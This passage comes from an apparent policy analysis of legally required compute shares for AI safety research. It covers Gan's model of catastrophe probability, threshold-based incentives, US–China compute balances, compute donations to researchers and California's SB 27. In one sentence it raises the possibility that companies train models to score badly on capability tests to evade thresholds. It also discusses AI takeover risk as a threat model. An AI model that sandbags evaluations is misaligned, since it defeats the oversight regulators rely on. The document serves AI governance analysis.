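Gan measures risk as the probability that people permanently lose control of AI. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning in the baseline happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Compared with a 5% share, a 25% share speeds up learning by a factor of

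0.5 + 0.5 × √(0.25 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 1.6.

Five times the compute therefore produces only about 60% more knowledge per month.

Gan's main results assume that customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken from compute that would otherwise serve customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51% instead. If the probability starts at 25%, using more of the compute early lowers it to 14%.

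Gan assumed starting risks of 75% and 25%, taking the first from the AI Futures Project's example and adding the second as a lower case. Gan also assumed the benefit of safety research, choosing its strength so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, another number from the same example. The results depend on these assumptions, so they can't show that a safety minimum would prevent a third of catastrophes.

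The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%. Gan's model also assumes a single company, perfect enforcement and no reaction from rivals. Its reasoning about timing and about who pays is probably the most useful part for a legislator.

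Gan's result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's proposal to start gradually. The best rule Gan found in which customers give up the compute puts more than a third of compute into safety at the beginning and reduces the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Knowledge gained early protects against all the remaining risk, and customers lose less at that stage because models are weaker and there is less compute to give up. The AI Futures Project starts with a low minimum because nobody has tested the rules on publication. A government could satisfy both arguments by running its pilot before AI automates software engineering, then setting a high minimum as soon as the takeoff period begins.

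### Incentives that apply past a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP) shares the concern about automated AI research but doesn't recommend a fixed percentage. In August 2026 it proposed that the government specify which research activities would likely pose severe risks. Incentives would apply only to companies that crossed one of those thresholds, and would shift their compute and staff towards safety research, protecting society against AI, or serving customers and developing new applications.

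A threshold could be a set speed of improvement in a model's abilities. It could also be a particular danger, such as a model that finds an efficient way to break a major form of encryption, or a series of incidents in which misaligned models do more than a set amount of harm. IFP gives these as examples and leaves the choice to further analysis. It wants the federal testing center to develop guidelines now, including how to divide resources between capability research and work on alignment, monitoring and control. The center could also sign contracts with AI companies to subsidise compute for their alignment teams.

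IFP judges near-term policies by whether they concentrate on serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and remain worthwhile if the feared risks never appear. The policies should also not put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create powers that officials could misuse. If automated research turned out to be harmless, a permanent 25% minimum would do badly on several of these tests and a 5% pilot would do much better, because the 25% minimum would have made companies give up a quarter of their compute for little benefit.

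A government that waits for a threshold may recognise it too late. The AI Futures Project warns that models could pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that models have passed the first one. Incentives also need to be large. At $2 per GPU-hour, a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 would cost about $7.6 billion a year to rent, so a modest tax credit wouldn't persuade a company to move that much compute.

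A fixed share could also take effect only when models reach a certain level of capability. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety when models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The pseudonymous author took the 25% from the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, and says it is a heavy simplification to assume that danger doubles with every five points. A public score would be easier to apply than a judgement about severe risk, although companies might train models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by retraining the models on the tested tasks and reviewing how the company had trained them.

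### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some genuine safety research also advances AI capabilities, so critics can argue that a legal minimum of safety compute would speed up the progress it was meant to balance.

How serious this is depends on where the compute comes from. If the government only requires 25% for safety, a company can take all of that from the compute that serves customers and keep its capability research at full size, so any useful by-products make progress faster than before. If the government also requires 70% for customers, capability research falls to 5%, and by-products worth another 5% still leave it with far less than it had. A safety minimum is therefore much safer alongside a limit on capability research.

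A limit by itself has the opposite problem, because most of the compute it frees may go to customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a limit cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of a company's compute. The share for customers rises from 19% to 51%, while other research, which includes safety, rises only from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by automated research) by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

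In Gan's results, the most important unknown in setting a constant minimum is how much safety research advances capabilities as a by-product. Uncertainty about how productive safety research is changes the best choice very little. But if safety research also advances capabilities, customers lose less from any given rule, so a regulator could require more safety compute. In the main case where customers can use all the freed compute, not knowing the size of this by-product raises the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Regulators could learn about it during a pilot by having auditors estimate how much published safety research had improved the companies' models.

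### Foreign rivals

If only the United States required a minimum of safety compute, Chinese companies could catch up. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months, and the AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development stopped, longer than the current lead, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods. The government could drop the requirement if China came close, but this would be less effective if officials misjudged the lead or if companies needed months to restart large projects.

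In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. But the AI Futures Project's full plan would use up much of that advantage in research. If China has 100 units of AI compute, the United States has 900. If both spend half on capability research, the United States starts with 450 units of research compute and China with 50. If the United States then cuts its research share to 5%, it has 45 units to China's 50.

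The United States would still own the other 855 units and could move some of them back. A 5% safety minimum would also be much less risky than the full plan, since a company could meet it without slowing capability research much. Parrack discusses two risks, that China might pool its compute while American companies could not, and that export controls on chips might fail. Either would make a large cut harder to justify.

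Publication adds a further risk, because Chinese companies could read American research that improves capabilities. Sharing research that only improves safety would be welcome, since a dangerous Chinese model could harm people everywhere. The AI Futures Project limits its domestic publication rule to safety research partly because of the risk from sharing capabilities research, and favours publishing all AI research only as part of an international agreement.

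### Gifts of compute to outside researchers

A safety minimum could widen the gap between companies and universities. Companies would hire more safety researchers and give them tens of thousands of chips, while a typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four. Universities would get the published results and code but often couldn't repeat the experiments. IFP's compute subsidies for companies' alignment teams would have the same drawback if the government offered nothing similar to outsiders.

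The AI Futures Project's answer is to let companies meet the minimum by donating compute to nonprofits. Small donations could make a large difference. One percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 17,400 H100-equivalents, and in a year these would supply

17,400 × 8,760 ≈ 152 million GPU-hours,

enough for about 3,000 awards of 50,000 GPU-hours. That is five times as many chips as NAIRR's machines had in January 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, the gift would be worth about $305 million.

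If gifts are optional, though, companies have little reason to make them. A company can use the compute it keeps to attract researchers, improve its products and learn about its own models, whereas donated compute may help someone find embarrassing faults in those models. A legislature that wants to help universities should therefore reserve part of the minimum for outsiders. With a minimum of 5%, for example, a company could keep four percentage points and give one to universities, nonprofits and public evaluators. The AI Futures Project's wording mentions only AI safety nonprofits, so a law would need a broader definition to include government testers and perhaps some university groups.

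The company also shouldn't choose who receives the gifts, because researchers would then have a reason to avoid offending it, as those who rely on free credits do now. A public programme such as NAIRR could take in the compute and award it through its usual review, excluding companies that have a conflict of interest from the decisions. The law should count gifts by computing power rather than chip hours, so companies couldn't meet the requirement with their oldest hardware. It should also let recipients exchange some of the compute for API credits or for secure access to closed models.

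Donated compute would not pay for the extra colleagues that CSET's respondents generally wanted first. Governments would have to add research grants or let companies provide part of their contribution in cash.

Requiring companies to donate compute could face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate raisin growers for crops it made them set aside. Courts might treat chip time differently because it is a service rather than a crop, and a company would have a weaker case if it could do its own research instead of donating. A charge on developers, such as the surcharge proposed in California, would be a more familiar way to pay for outside research.

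### What legislatures have taken up

No legislature appears to have enacted a safety compute minimum, but a California bill would let a state agency set one. Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), on December 7, 2026, with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. The legislative session starts in earnest on January 4, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

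SB 27's most immediate measure is a cap on the share of compute that the largest developers may use for research and development on frontier AI. The cap would start in April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also set a minimum amount of compute for safety. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed reading of the bill, describes this power as covering both safety and security. A company might then be able to count protection against theft of its models towards the minimum, which is valuable but does little to explain why models misbehave.

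The proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act doesn't yet give a percentage for its cap. It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it wouldn't cover universities. Developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their compute between risk mitigation, research and customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

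Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but they find serious gaps in it. Companies could do research with models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which the cap doesn't cover, or let outside firms do the research for them. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations. The bill doesn't require independent verification of the reports until October 2028, 15 months after the state could first set a safety minimum. In November, Lifland (2026) had argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that verified reports should come first, because a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

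Some supporters of AI regulation also have doubts about rules based on shares of compute. Mowshowitz, who endorses SB 27, reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but worries about such caps. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) points out that the override of state laws in the draft Great American AI Act could also conflict with California's new bills.

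Six AI and chip companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. They promised to monitor the abilities and alignment of their models, with checks by internal teams and independent auditors. Gan notes that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.
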